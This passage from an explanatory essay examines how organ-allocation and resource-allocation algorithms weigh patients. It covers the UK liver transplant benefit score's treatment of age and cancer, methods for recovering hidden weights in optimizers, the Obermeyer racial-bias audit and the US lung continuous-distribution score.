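Older people may die sooner than younger people with the same UKELD. If so, the allocation score was capturing a risk that the blood tests missed. The Edinburgh researchers report that death rates became equal across age groups after the scheme began, which someone could reasonably call fairer than the old system. But they warn that biases in the waiting-list data could distort the predictions. A registry records a person's survival without a transplant only until they get one. If doctors had tended to give livers quickly to the sickest young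 patients, the young patients left on the list would have been less sick, making youth look safer than it was.

There is also a good argument for first helping the people who can't wait. Suppose another liver will arrive in two years. If A gets the first liver, C can have the second and both live, but if C gets the first, A dies before the second arrives. The score doesn't make this calculation, since it compares having this liver with never having a transplant. But ranking by need often produces the same order.

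The argument depends on C eventually getting a liver. If new patients like A join the list every month, C may keep dropping behind them until C is as close to death as they are. By then C may be too ill for surgery. Waiting can also do serious damage to patients who survive it. One person who had a transplant at 39 described waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second.

### Did the scheme save lives?

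The designers' own evaluation supports the scheme. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes two models, one of survival on the waiting list and one of survival after a transplant. The designers then simulated what would have happened to a separate group of patients if livers had gone to those with the greatest need, those who would live longest after a transplant, or those with the greatest difference between predicted survival with and without one. They compared deaths on the list and life-years under each rule, and chose the third.

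The real scheme had substantial benefits in its first two years. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and patients survived longer after joining the list. Survival after transplants didn't get worse, even though giving livers to sicker people could easily have led to more deaths after surgery.

The 2025 monitoring report gives an idea of the size of the effect, and covers a longer period. It counts adults who died or became too ill for a transplant:

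| | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year of joining the list | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Within two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

The ranges cover different years. About 950 adults join the non-emergency list each year, so the best year had roughly 40 to 50 fewer deaths and removals than expected from the earlier rates, and the worst had perhaps 10 to 20 more. The report found no significant change in survival 90 days or one year after a transplant.

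On these figures alone, the early improvement looks uncertain. But the scheme has had fewer livers to allocate. Surgeons performed 1,017 transplants from deceased donors in the year before it began and an average of 883 a year afterwards, including during the pandemic. New registrations stayed at almost 1,170 a year. If supply falls and the death rate stays about the same, the allocation rule may be working better than it appears to from the death rate alone.

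It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from the score, because the UK began ranking patients nationally at the same time. Very sick people in regions with few donors could then get livers from elsewhere. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change, together with a better measure of need, explains the fall in deaths. The before-and-after comparison can't rule out that a national list ranked by UKELD would have achieved much of the same improvement while penalising younger patients less.

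### Why did cancer raise predicted survival?

Another problem was that patients with liver cancer rarely got livers through the score in its first three years. The scheme's monitoring committee raised concerns about how few offers they were receiving.

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, The Lancet, 2023) drew attention to the cause. If two patients were otherwise identical, the score predicted that the one with cancer would survive longer without a transplant, so that patient seemed to need the liver less.

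The score used separate models for patients with and without cancer, which may explain how this happened. Survival models of this type start with a baseline survival rate and adjust it for each patient's risk:

chance of surviving = baseline chance ^ relative risk.

Suppose the baseline chance of surviving a year is 80% in the model for patients without cancer and 90% in the model for patients with it. A patient whose relative risk is 2 has a 64% chance (0.8²) under the first and an 81% chance (0.9²) under the second. The cancer model could have a higher baseline if the cancer patients in the data were healthier in other ways, perhaps because doctors had listed them for a tumour rather than a failing liver. Each model might fit its own patients well, and someone checking the effect of each variable within one model would see nothing strange. They would have to run the same patient through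 both models to see that having cancer raised the predicted chance of survival.

The correction took years. The original models used 3,859 registrations for chronic liver disease and 660 for liver cancer. By 2020, NHS Blood and Transplant had assembled 4,476 and 1,234, respectively. Its *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score* reports that the new estimates produced unexpected results, so the statisticians examined the baseline. The baseline had come from the earliest year of registrations, and in spring 2021 the advisory group agreed to use patients registered in 2013–16 instead.

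The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the launch. On 23 May 2023, officials set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, so two of these patients who differed only in whether they were in hospital would now get the same score. Neither change removed the five-year cap.

Routine maintenance could also cause problems. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change that, for eight days, affected how many patients appeared in the liver rankings.

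### Should a prediction decide who gets a liver?

Narayanan and colleagues are known for arguing that institutions should often refuse to make decisions about people by predicting their futures. They are more cautious in their essay on livers, where they accept that someone has to rank many patients quickly, that health is easier to predict than crime, and that the new scheme saved more lives than the old one.

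The essay objects to both what the score predicts and how officials settled on it. The modelers wanted to measure the whole benefit of a transplant but used survival over five years because they could measure it. The essay also argues that automation makes utilitarian objectives more attractive because they are easy to calculate. A committee could hardly agree on a penalty for patients who drank, or a bonus for those born with liver disease, so it adds up years of life instead. The essay doesn't necessarily oppose that objective, but it argues that the public should choose it openly.

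The first objection is very strong, and even a committed utilitarian should want to fix the score because of it. Counting all the years of life a transplant provides would usually have favoured younger patients, so the score did not serve the goal it was designed for. The second objection would remain after the fix, because a score that counted lifetime gains could put C ahead of A even if A had a month to live and C could wait three years.

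A reader replied beneath the essay that some rule is inevitable and that the old one was statistical too. The reader is right about UKELD, which also predicts death. A lottery or waiting time, which the scheme uses for variant syndromes, would avoid prediction, but some patients who couldn't wait would die while others could have waited. Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) defend prediction in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* on the grounds that the alternatives would lose lives or years of life.

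They also surveyed 172 adults in the UK. Among those asked about a medical prediction unrelated to the patient's behaviour, 91.9% found it acceptable to give the patient lower priority. Among those asked about a prediction that the patient wouldn't take the necessary medication, 69.8% did. This suggests that many people accept the use of predictions in principle, but it isn't evidence that they would accept a five-year cap or a rule under which being 30 counts against a patient.

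Specialists disagree about how much to rely on predictions of survival. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* favours benefit scores and maintains that doctors can accurately predict survival after a transplant, but it acknowledges that the field has no consensus on whether benefit should count at all. The British Liver Trust tells patients that such predictions are difficult. If the Trust is right, ranking patients by need has a practical advantage, because it only requires predicting survival without a transplant.

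### What did the 2025 review recommend?

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025 and asked patients what it should aim for. Seven patient organizations responded jointly in April in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins before middle age. The organizations asked the reviewers to reconsider the weight on age, consider benefits beyond five years, and have independent experts check the calculation. They also still asked whether the 2022 correction had helped cancer patients.

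The charities also wanted the score to include quality of life, so that patients with a poor quality of life on the waiting list would get higher priority. That would help someone who can't sleep or work because of itching but is unlikely to die soon. Including quality of life in a different way could have the opposite effect. Narayanan and colleagues warn that a formula that multiplies each year after a transplant by its quality can lower the priority of disabled people.

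The reviewers presented draft recommendations in September. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to them, describes proposals to:

- base the score on need, using quality of life and other clinical factors as well as UKELD;
- stop using age as an "unadjusted variable";
- bring cancer and variant syndromes into the same system, with standard extra points for some diagnoses;
- let patients appeal against their priority;
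- provide a tool for calculating scores.

A score based on need would be easier to explain, and the tool would have spared Meredith much of her search. But switching from benefit to need wouldn't by itself help younger patients, because the existing score already ranks people mostly by need. How the score treats age matters more. Ignoring age would correct an error if older patients only appear to be at greater risk because of biased data, but if they do die sooner at the same UKELD score, it will probably lead to more deaths among them.

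In the ventilator studies, using age only to predict survival gave older people lower priority, because the score predicted who would survive with treatment. The liver score used age in the same way but gave them higher priority, because it mostly predicted who would die without a transplant. A rule for or against including age therefore doesn't determine whom a score will favour.

PSC Support welcomed the proposals, but until the new system had proved fair, it wanted local doctors to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Some doctors had used those livers to help patients whom the national score left waiting. The charity was also worried by the review's finding that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

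In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that the work would move into implementation, but gave no date for the new scheme. He named two people to lead the work, including Ian Rowe, a co-author of both the Lancet letter about cancer and the Edinburgh study of age.

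## How can hidden weights be recovered and shown?

Sarah Meredith used an online calculator to find out how the UK's liver score treated younger patients. Most people affected by an optimizer have no such tool, and the managers who run it may not know whom it favours either. Analysts can often identify whom it favours by comparing the plans it could have produced, testing its constraints, working backwards from past decisions, or checking who received what.

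### Three plans for a mobile clinic

Suppose a mobile clinic divides its time between a city and the surrounding villages. The more time it spends driving, the fewer people it treats:

| Plan | Urban patients | Rural patients | Total | Urban places lost per extra rural patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0 | 900 | – |
| B | 700 | 100 | 800 | 2 |
| C | 400 | 200 | 600 | 3 |

These plans lie on a trade-off frontier, which means the clinic can't treat more people in one place without treating fewer in the other. A plan for 600 urban and 100 rural patients would fall short of the frontier, because B treats 100 more urban patients and just as many rural ones.

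If a program maximizes urban patients + *w* × rural patients, it returns A when *w* is below 2, B when *w* is between 2 and 3, and C when *w* is above 3. A program that counts all patients equally sets *w* to 1, so it returns A and the villages get nothing. Managers may struggle to say what *w* should be, but they can discuss whether treating 100 more rural patients is worth treating 200 fewer urban ones.

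Modelers often trace a frontier by trying many weights, but this can miss some plans. Suppose the clinic must pick one plan for the year, and a fourth option would treat 530 urban and 150 rural patients. No other plan treats more patients in both places, but the fourth doesn't score highest at any value of *w*, because it outscores B only if *w* is above 3.4 and C only if *w* is below 2.6. The modeler can find it by maximizing urban patients while requiring at least 150 rural ones.

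Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, drew a frontier for PROGRESA, a program that began paying cash to poor Mexican families in 1997. Officials introduced it in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in 186 others two years later, so the researchers could estimate how much different kinds of household gained. They then predicted the average results if the program had ranked 7,767 households differently and paid the same number of them:

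| What the ranking favours | Consumption per person, compared with the actual ranking | Missed school days per child per month | Sick days per child per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ranking (1999) | – | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Consumption only | +1.6% | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Schooling only | −0.5% | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Child health only | −0.9% | 0.172 | 0.600 |
| Preferences of surveyed residents | +1.4% | 0.162 | 0.634 |

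The residents' ranking does better than the actual one on all three averages. But averages ignore who gains, and the actual ranking gave strong priority to households whose heads had little education, so it wasn't necessarily a mistake. The differences are also small. Under the schooling ranking, each child would miss about one fewer day of school every three and a half years, but richer households would be favoured instead of poorer ones. The choice of ranking would matter a great deal to the families who lost their payments, which someone who looked only at the frontier could miss.

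Officials can also compare options in this way before they decide. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) explain that many school districts spread start times across the morning so that one bus can serve several schools. This saves money, but early starts may harm teenagers' health. Boston held a competition for a better routing method, partly to model policy changes. The winning algorithm reduced the bus fleet by 7% in 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, describes a later project on start times for 133 schools in San Francisco. For disaster relief, *Multi objective optimization for humanitarian logistics operations* (Serrato-Garcia, Mora-Vargas and Murillo, 2016) presents a system that shows the frontier between economic cost and deprivation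 cost, though it was tested only on a numerical illustration.

### What does a minimum guarantee cost?

Suppose that instead of using a weight, the clinic's managers maximize the number of urban patients but require at least 50 rural ones. If the clinic can mix plans, it can spend half the year on A and half on B and treat 800 urban patients. Lowering the minimum to 49 would let it treat 802. The requirement's shadow price, which is how much the objective would change if the managers loosened the requirement by one unit, is therefore 2. With a minimum of 150, the clinic would mix B and C, and the shadow price would be 3.

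A minimum therefore implies a weight too. Managers who require at least 150 rural patients give up three urban places to serve the 150th, whether or not anyone told them. For many models, standard software can report shadow prices along with the plan, so this method often takes the least work.

The shadow price holds only for small changes in the minimum. It is 2 at a minimum of 50, but raising the minimum from 50 to 200 would remove 400 urban places, not the 300 that a price of 2 implies. At exactly 100 there are two shadow prices, because lowering the minimum by one frees 2 urban places and raising it by one removes 3. The shadow price also depends on the objective. If the program maximized the total number of patients, the price at a minimum of 50 would be 1, because the added rural patient would count too.

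The shadow price can also be misleading if the clinic can't mix plans. With a minimum of 50, the program chooses plan B, and lowering the minimum to 49 changes nothing. The requirement therefore seems to have no effect, although removing it would open up 200 urban places.

Analysts can avoid these problems by solving the whole model again with a looser requirement. *A Multi-Stage Stochastic Programming Approach to Epidemic Resource Allocation with Equity Considerations* (2021) did this for a $24 million budget to fight an epidemic in three countries. The model predicted a total of 12,769 infections and funerals under a strict equal-capacity rule, 16% more than the 10,995 it predicted under a relaxed one. Two other fairness rules, based on infections and prevalence, made no significant difference, so the effect of requiring fairness depended on the rule, even within one model.

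People who lose out may want an explanation of the plan instead of a price. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a resident asking why no facility has opened in their district. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different plan. Here, it might be that the district would have got a facility if 10% more people had lived there. Few methods can calculate such explanations for models with whole-number decisions, such as whether to open a clinic, and some earlier ones could change only the objective. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) extends the approach to changes in the constraints.

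What people learn from an explanation depends on which numbers the analyst allows to change. Suppose the clinic sets *w* at 2.5 and chooses B, and villagers ask why it didn't choose C. One correct answer is that it would have chosen C if the last 100 rural patients had taken up fewer than 250 urban places, perhaps because of a better road. Another is that it would have chosen C if managers had counted a rural patient as more than three urban ones. The first answer makes the plan seem like a result of geography, while the second shows villagers that it depends on a judgment by managers, which they can dispute.

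### Working backwards from a past choice

Often the weights were never written down, but the planners' decisions were recorded. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes a method that takes decisions as input and finds an objective, constraints or both that would make those decisions optimal or nearly so.

Suppose the clinic chose B last year. If it was maximizing urban patients + *w* × rural patients, then:

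- B was at least as good as A, so 700 + 100*w* ≥ 900 and *w* is at least 2.
- B was at least as good as C, so 700 + 100*w* ≥ 400 + 200*w* and *w* is at most 3.

The choice implies only that a rural patient counted for between 2 and 3 urban ones. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about a planner who repeatedly faces one fixed problem. The data show the planner's decision, but a range of objectives is compatible with it. A choice under different conditions would reveal more. If a new road changed the rates and the clinic turned down a plan that gave up 2.5 urban places per extra rural patient, *w* would have to be between 2 and 2.5.

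Real planners are also inconsistent. Suppose one manager chose A last year and another chose C this year, from the same three plans. Choosing A implies a *w* of at most 2 and choosing C a *w* of at least 3, so no single weight explains both. A common remedy is to find the weight that minimizes the total amount by which the past choices fall short of the best available score. Here that total is 100 for any *w* from 2 to 3, and B scores best for every *w* strictly between those values, though neither manager chose it. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, calls such results "compromise weights". Kitaoka instead looks for weights that lead to plans better than the past ones on every component, which helps to improve on planners' choices but not to find out what they valued.

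In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried the method at a plant run by the chemical company Dow, where several planners schedule the production of eight products. The researchers estimated the weights from 50 of the planners' past plans and tested the predictions on another 20, repeating this with five random splits of the 70 plans. Their formula had seven parts: the cost of holding stock, four penalties for stock outside its target range, and penalties for irregular production cycles and for gaps in production.

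The weight on holding cost came out as zero, although it was the only cost that anyone could easily measure. Having too little stock mattered much more than having too much. A model that minimized only holding costs predicted far lower stocks than the planners kept.

The researchers then asked a planner whether the results were right, a check that more studies of this kind should include. They turned the weights into 11 statements about how planners think, and the planner confirmed nine and rejected two. One of the rejected statements was that planners care more about stock at the end of a production run than at the start. When the researchers let the weights vary over the planning period, the estimates reversed and matched the planner's view. The first formula had predicted the plans reasonably well but misrepresented this priority.

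The weights also varied by product, and the planner confirmed that some products get more attention because of their profit margins or their customers. But Dow didn't reveal whether the estimated ranking of products was correct. A high penalty for running short might mean that the product's customers were important, or that forecasts for it were usually too low and planners kept extra stock to compensate. This makes it hard to tell from the penalties which customers a company protects.

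A mistake about the constraints can be just as misleading. If a donor had required the clinic to treat at least 100 rural patients, the managers could not have chosen A. Choosing B would then show only that *w* was at most 3, so the managers might have placed no value on rural patients. If floods had also ruled out C, the choice of B would show nothing about *w*.

### What did a Mexican cash program value?

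The clinic's inferred weight may reflect a difference in how much patients benefit. If a rural patient gains 2.5 times as much health from a visit as an urban one, a weight of 2 to 3 per patient is equivalent to 0.8 to 1.2 per unit of health. That range includes 1, so the managers could have chosen B while caring equally about everyone's health.

Björkegren and colleagues built their study of PROGRESA around this distinction. In simplified form, they assumed that officials ranked households by

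household's weight × (value of its expected gains + a fixed value for receiving the money).

The study first used the program's randomized introduction to estimate how much households gained, then found the weights that best explained the ranking. To separate gains from weights, it assumed that some household characteristics, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, affected how much a household gained but not how much weight the program gave it.

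The table shows how much one household counted relative to another that was otherwise similar. The last column comes from a 2023 survey of about 420 Mexican residents:

| | 1999 ranking, ignoring gains | 1999 ranking, allowing for gains | 2003 ranking, allowing for gains | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
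| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Indigenous households ranked high in 1999, but their implied weight fell below 1 once the researchers accounted for how much more these households gained from the money. The first column lacks this adjustment, so it seems to show favouritism. Merely counting indigenous recipients would give the same wrong impression of the program's values.

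The exact weight on indigenous households is less certain. When the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of on a logarithmic scale, the weight was above 1, though still lower than the ranking alone would suggest. Larger gains therefore probably explain much of these households' priority, but the results don't establish that the program valued them less than others.

The weights also don't describe what officials were thinking. Officials built the ranking from a score that predicted poverty, without the later estimates of who would gain most. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that officials may have held different beliefs about the effects, and suggest using the results to correct a policy if its makers don't recognize the implied weights as their own. That seems the best use of the method, because an official who learns that a rule gives one group a weight of 0.84 can change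 the rule, whether or not anyone intended that weight.

Inferred weights can also show how extreme a familiar rule is. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025), Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues studied a charity's cash transfers in Kenya, where the poorest households didn't always gain the most. They found that, under standard criteria, choosing recipients by poverty alone made sense only if the planner's preferences were "extremely redistributive".

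### Do people with equal need get equal treatment?

An audit by group doesn't require a theory of what the planner was maximizing. It compares what people with the same need received. Suppose 1,400 urban and 400 rural people need the clinic, which follows plan B:

| | Urban people treated | Rural people treated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe need | 360 of 400 (90%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Mild need | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
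| Everyone | 700 of 1,400 (50%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

The gap is 50 percentage points among people with severe need but 25 overall, because a larger share of the rural people are severely ill. An auditor without data on need would see only the bottom row.

The best-known audit of this kind is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programs that give people with complex illnesses extra help. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. Other researchers later ran a similar check on whether a given SOFA score corresponded to the same risk for Black and white patients.

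At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, so ranking patients by predicted cost understated how sick Black patients were. The researchers suggest several reasons for the cost gap, including barriers to getting care and distrust of doctors. An audit that compared the scores with costs would have found almost nothing wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs.

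The study's most quoted result is that fixing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This came from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It isn't what a hospital would get by retraining the algorithm. When the researchers trained new versions on the hospital's own data, the Black share of the top 3% depended on what each version predicted:

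| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also selected patients who accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which would matter to an insurer that mainly wanted to save money. Choosing between the two predictions involves another trade-off that the audit can't resolve.

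The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study came out, this change was still experimental, but they hoped to include it in a later version of the product. A year later, the San Francisco Chronicle asked Obermeyer to examine Stanford's vaccine formula.

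Audits like this are rare because companies seldom give outsiders the scores, the formula and the patients' later outcomes together. The result depends on how auditors measure need. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses, instead of the same number of illnesses, the gap in yearly costs fell from $1,801 to $1,144. A count of diagnoses can also miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, who tend to be overlooked by a cost-based score as well.

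### Testing a rule on invented people

An auditor without records can still run invented cases through a rule. Suppose a clinic gives priority to people who made the most medical visits last year. The auditor could invent two patients with the same illness, one who lives near a hospital and made six visits, and one who lives two hours away and made one visit. The rule would put the patient who lives near the hospital first.

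Changing only the address wouldn't reveal this, because the rule doesn't use addresses. The auditor has to change the inputs that tend to go with living far away. For the same reason, switching a patient's recorded race wouldn't have revealed the problem with the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

A few such cases could have revealed the problem with Stanford's formula before the hospital released its list. Government Technology reports that the epidemiologist Whitney Robinson later compared a 68-year-old radiologist working from home with 29-year-old residents in the emergency department. Obermeyer thought the formula gave too much weight to the risk of severe illness and too little to the risk of infection. Similar tests could have revealed the liver score's problems with cancer and age.

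Invented cases are easy to make and protect patients' privacy, but someone has to think of the right ones. They also can't show how many real people a fault affects. The fault behind a strange result for an invented 29-year-old with no assigned location might affect one employee or, as at Stanford, most of the doctors in training.

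## How can people set the weights on purpose?

If the people in charge choose and publish a program's weights, an auditor doesn't have to recover them. The United States has allocated donor lungs with a published score since March 2023. Other institutions have divided their supply into shares for different groups, or asked the people affected to help write the formula. Each approach makes the choice easier to see and to dispute.

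### A hundred points for a lung

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for sharing out organs in the US, used to sort lung patients into classes and work through the classes in order. Someone just outside a boundary could come after everyone inside it. Under the new method, called continuous distribution, each patient gets a score out of 100 for each lung on offer, and the highest score goes first. OPTN's board approved the idea in December 2018, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American allocation scores. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the maximum points before and after a disputed change in 2026:

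| What earns points | From March 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Long expected survival over the five years after one | 25 | 23.6 |
| Being hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
| Being close to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

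One way to find such weights is to work backwards from the old policy, as *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* did for four factors. But the lung committee wanted to add height and antibodies, which the old policy left out, and perhaps nobody would defend the old weights. The committee therefore explored the analytic hierarchy process, a survey method in which people compare goals two at a time.

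Suppose someone says urgency matters twice as much as survival after the transplant, and survival matters twice as much as distance. The weights are then 57%, 29% and 14%. If the same person also says urgency matters three times as much as distance, the answers conflict, because the first two imply it matters four times as much. The method finds compromise weights and measures how inconsistent the answers were.

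A committee also needs to know how a set of weights would affect patients. OPTN used simulation for this and worked with MIT researchers on better tools. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) covers the kidney version and notes that policymakers' tools had advanced little since simulation arrived in 1995. Two of its coauthors, Bertsimas and Trichakis, had helped introduce the price of fairness.

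Published weights can still mislead. Survival after a transplant has a weight of 25, the same as urgency, but most patients have similar predictions. At the end of 2024, just over half of those waiting had between 1,360 and 1,485 expected days out of a possible 1,826, according to Valapour, Masotti and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. If points rise evenly with days, that whole span is worth only 1.7 points, while being under 18 is worth 20. Patients with the worst predictions made up 27.4% of the list and received 27.1% of the transplants, so the score barely seems to have held them back. (They also tended to be more urgent, which would have earned them points elsewhere.)

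### What happened to patients with type O blood?

People with type O blood can only receive lungs from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to anyone. Unless the score gives type O patients extra points, patients with other blood types take the only lungs type O patients can use. The simulation used to set the original points omitted blood-type screening, according to *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN. In the first six months, lung transplants rose by 11.2% overall but fell from 646 to 601 for type O patients (Medical Xpress, 2024).

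OPTN found the fault through routine monitoring and corrected it on 27 September 2023, less than seven months after the launch. UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023) gives the new points: 5 for type O, 2.24 for type B, 0.30 for type A and none for type AB. Over the next three months, transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6%, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*. OPTN (2025) recorded in a committee summary that about 14.5% of type O lungs still went to patients with other blood types after the correction.

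The 5 points for blood type were a published weight, but the damage came from the less visible scale that converts a blood type into a share of those points. Height may have a similar problem. Valapour and colleagues report that in 2024, candidates between 150 and 160 cm tall had the highest death rate of any height group. The shortest candidates, who get far more points, had a higher transplant rate than that group.

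The early results were good. In the first year, the transplant rate rose by 16%, and the rate at which patients died or became too sick for surgery fell by 29%, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*. The death rate on the list then rose again, from 13.4 per 100 patient-years in 2023 to 16.2 in 2024. Valapour and colleagues think this could be a temporary effect of the sickest patients leaving the list quickly at first. The supply of donors also grew over the same period, so the weights can't account for all the extra transplants.

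Some gaps remained. In 2024, Black candidates received 250 transplants per 100 patient-years, compared with 366 for white candidates. A study described by HealthDay found that women's adjusted transplant rate rose from 68% of men's in the year before the change to 84% in the year after. These comparisons don't show which part of the score, if any, causes the gaps.

### Five more points for distance

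Under the new score, the median distance lungs travelled rose from 193 nautical miles to 417 after the blood-type correction. The median number of hospitals that received an offer before one accepted rose from 4 to 10, according to the *Lung Continuous Distribution Six Month Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Weibel, 2023). Each refusal takes time, and the people placing organs can skip down the list to a hospital they expect to accept.

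Skipping patients on the waiting list had become common for all organs. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that it happened in 19% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024. In July 2025, HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) announced a pause in all new work on continuous distribution so that OPTN could deal with the problem first. The pause left the kidney and liver versions unfinished. HRSA's *A Year in Review* says it will last until OPTN completes the remedy.

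For lungs, OPTN's board voted 30 to 2 on 20 November 2025 to raise the weight on distance from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure. It cut every other weight by the same proportion. That sounds neutral, but it can reverse a ranking. Suppose two patients differ only in urgency and distance, and each scale runs from 0 to 1:

| | Urgency | Closeness | Points at 10% | Points at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
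| Patient P, sicker and far away | 0.6 | 0.2 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Patient Q, less sick and nearby | 0.3 | 0.9 | 16.5 | 20.6 |

The lung committee had opposed any immediate change. According to the board summary from OPTN (2025), skipping had already fallen almost to where it was before continuous distribution. The committee voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that a weight of 15% would be the most responsible choice if the board insisted on acting. In the committee's limited modelling, deaths on the waiting list rose as the weight went above 15%. With a revised distance scale, 15% avoided most of the harm to children and type O patients, though short patients remained vulnerable.

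One objection to explicit weights is that they invite lobbying, and this change gave people a precise number to lobby about. The new weights took effect in May 2026, and public comment opened on 20 May. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) offered a template letter and ready-made social media posts. The foundation reported that people sent nearly 350 comments through it.

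The letter says that initial modelling suggested more deaths among high-risk patients, a stronger claim than the board's summary, which mostly links higher mortality to weights above 15%. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, a professional body, made a more careful case (ISHLT, 2026). It objected that the board had acted before the committee's requested modelling was complete, and that nobody had shown that the weight on distance caused the skipping. It argued that skipping had also followed wider geographic sharing of livers and kidneys, without a composite score. This doesn't entirely help its case, because if wide sharing causes skipping, a heavier weight on distance might reduce it.

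Such lobbying has some value because it revealed a gap in the evidence, but it also favours patients whose disease has an organized charity. Keeping the weights private wouldn't have stopped pressure on the board, and it would have made it harder for outsiders to check what the pressure achieved. The emergency change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently. In June 2026, OPTN was still building the public dashboard that would show skipping organ by organ.

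Another worry is that hospitals could game the score, because they supply much of the information that earns points. Valapour and colleagues decline to report figures on patients' antibodies, which determine up to 5 points, because hospitals enter them mainly to keep as many donors as possible available to a patient, not to describe the patient accurately. Requests for exceptions to the standard score also rose after the launch, but patients can now have more than one exception, and some have risks the formula misses. The committee noticed that patients with diseases of the lung's blood vessels were more likely than others to die or become too sick for a transplant even after being granted an exception.

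### Ten treatments and two orders

The designers of a score must decide how many points of urgency a given disadvantage is worth. In a reserve system, they decide instead how much of the supply to guarantee each group. The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez proposed a reserve system for pandemic rationing in 2020. *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (Aziz and Brandl, 2021) describes their system, in which officials divide the supply into categories and each category can have its own ranking of patients.

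Suppose a hospital has 10 courses of a drug. It opens 6 to everyone and reserves 4 for patients from disadvantaged areas. It ranks all its patients by medical need, and those from disadvantaged areas come 1st, 4th, 6th, 9th, 10th, 12th and 13th.

| | Reserved courses go to | Open courses go to | Disadvantaged patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved courses first | 1, 4, 6, 9 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 5 |
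| Open courses first | 9, 10, 12, 13 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 7 |

If the hospital fills the reserved courses first, it treats the top ten patients, as it would have with no reserve. The reserve then only guarantees a minimum, which disadvantaged patients would have exceeded anyway. If the hospital fills the open courses first, the reserve adds to the courses that disadvantaged patients win in open competition, so patients 12 and 13 get the drug instead of 7 and 8. A hospital can also compromise by filling four open courses, then the reserved ones, then the last two open ones, which treats six disadvantaged patients.

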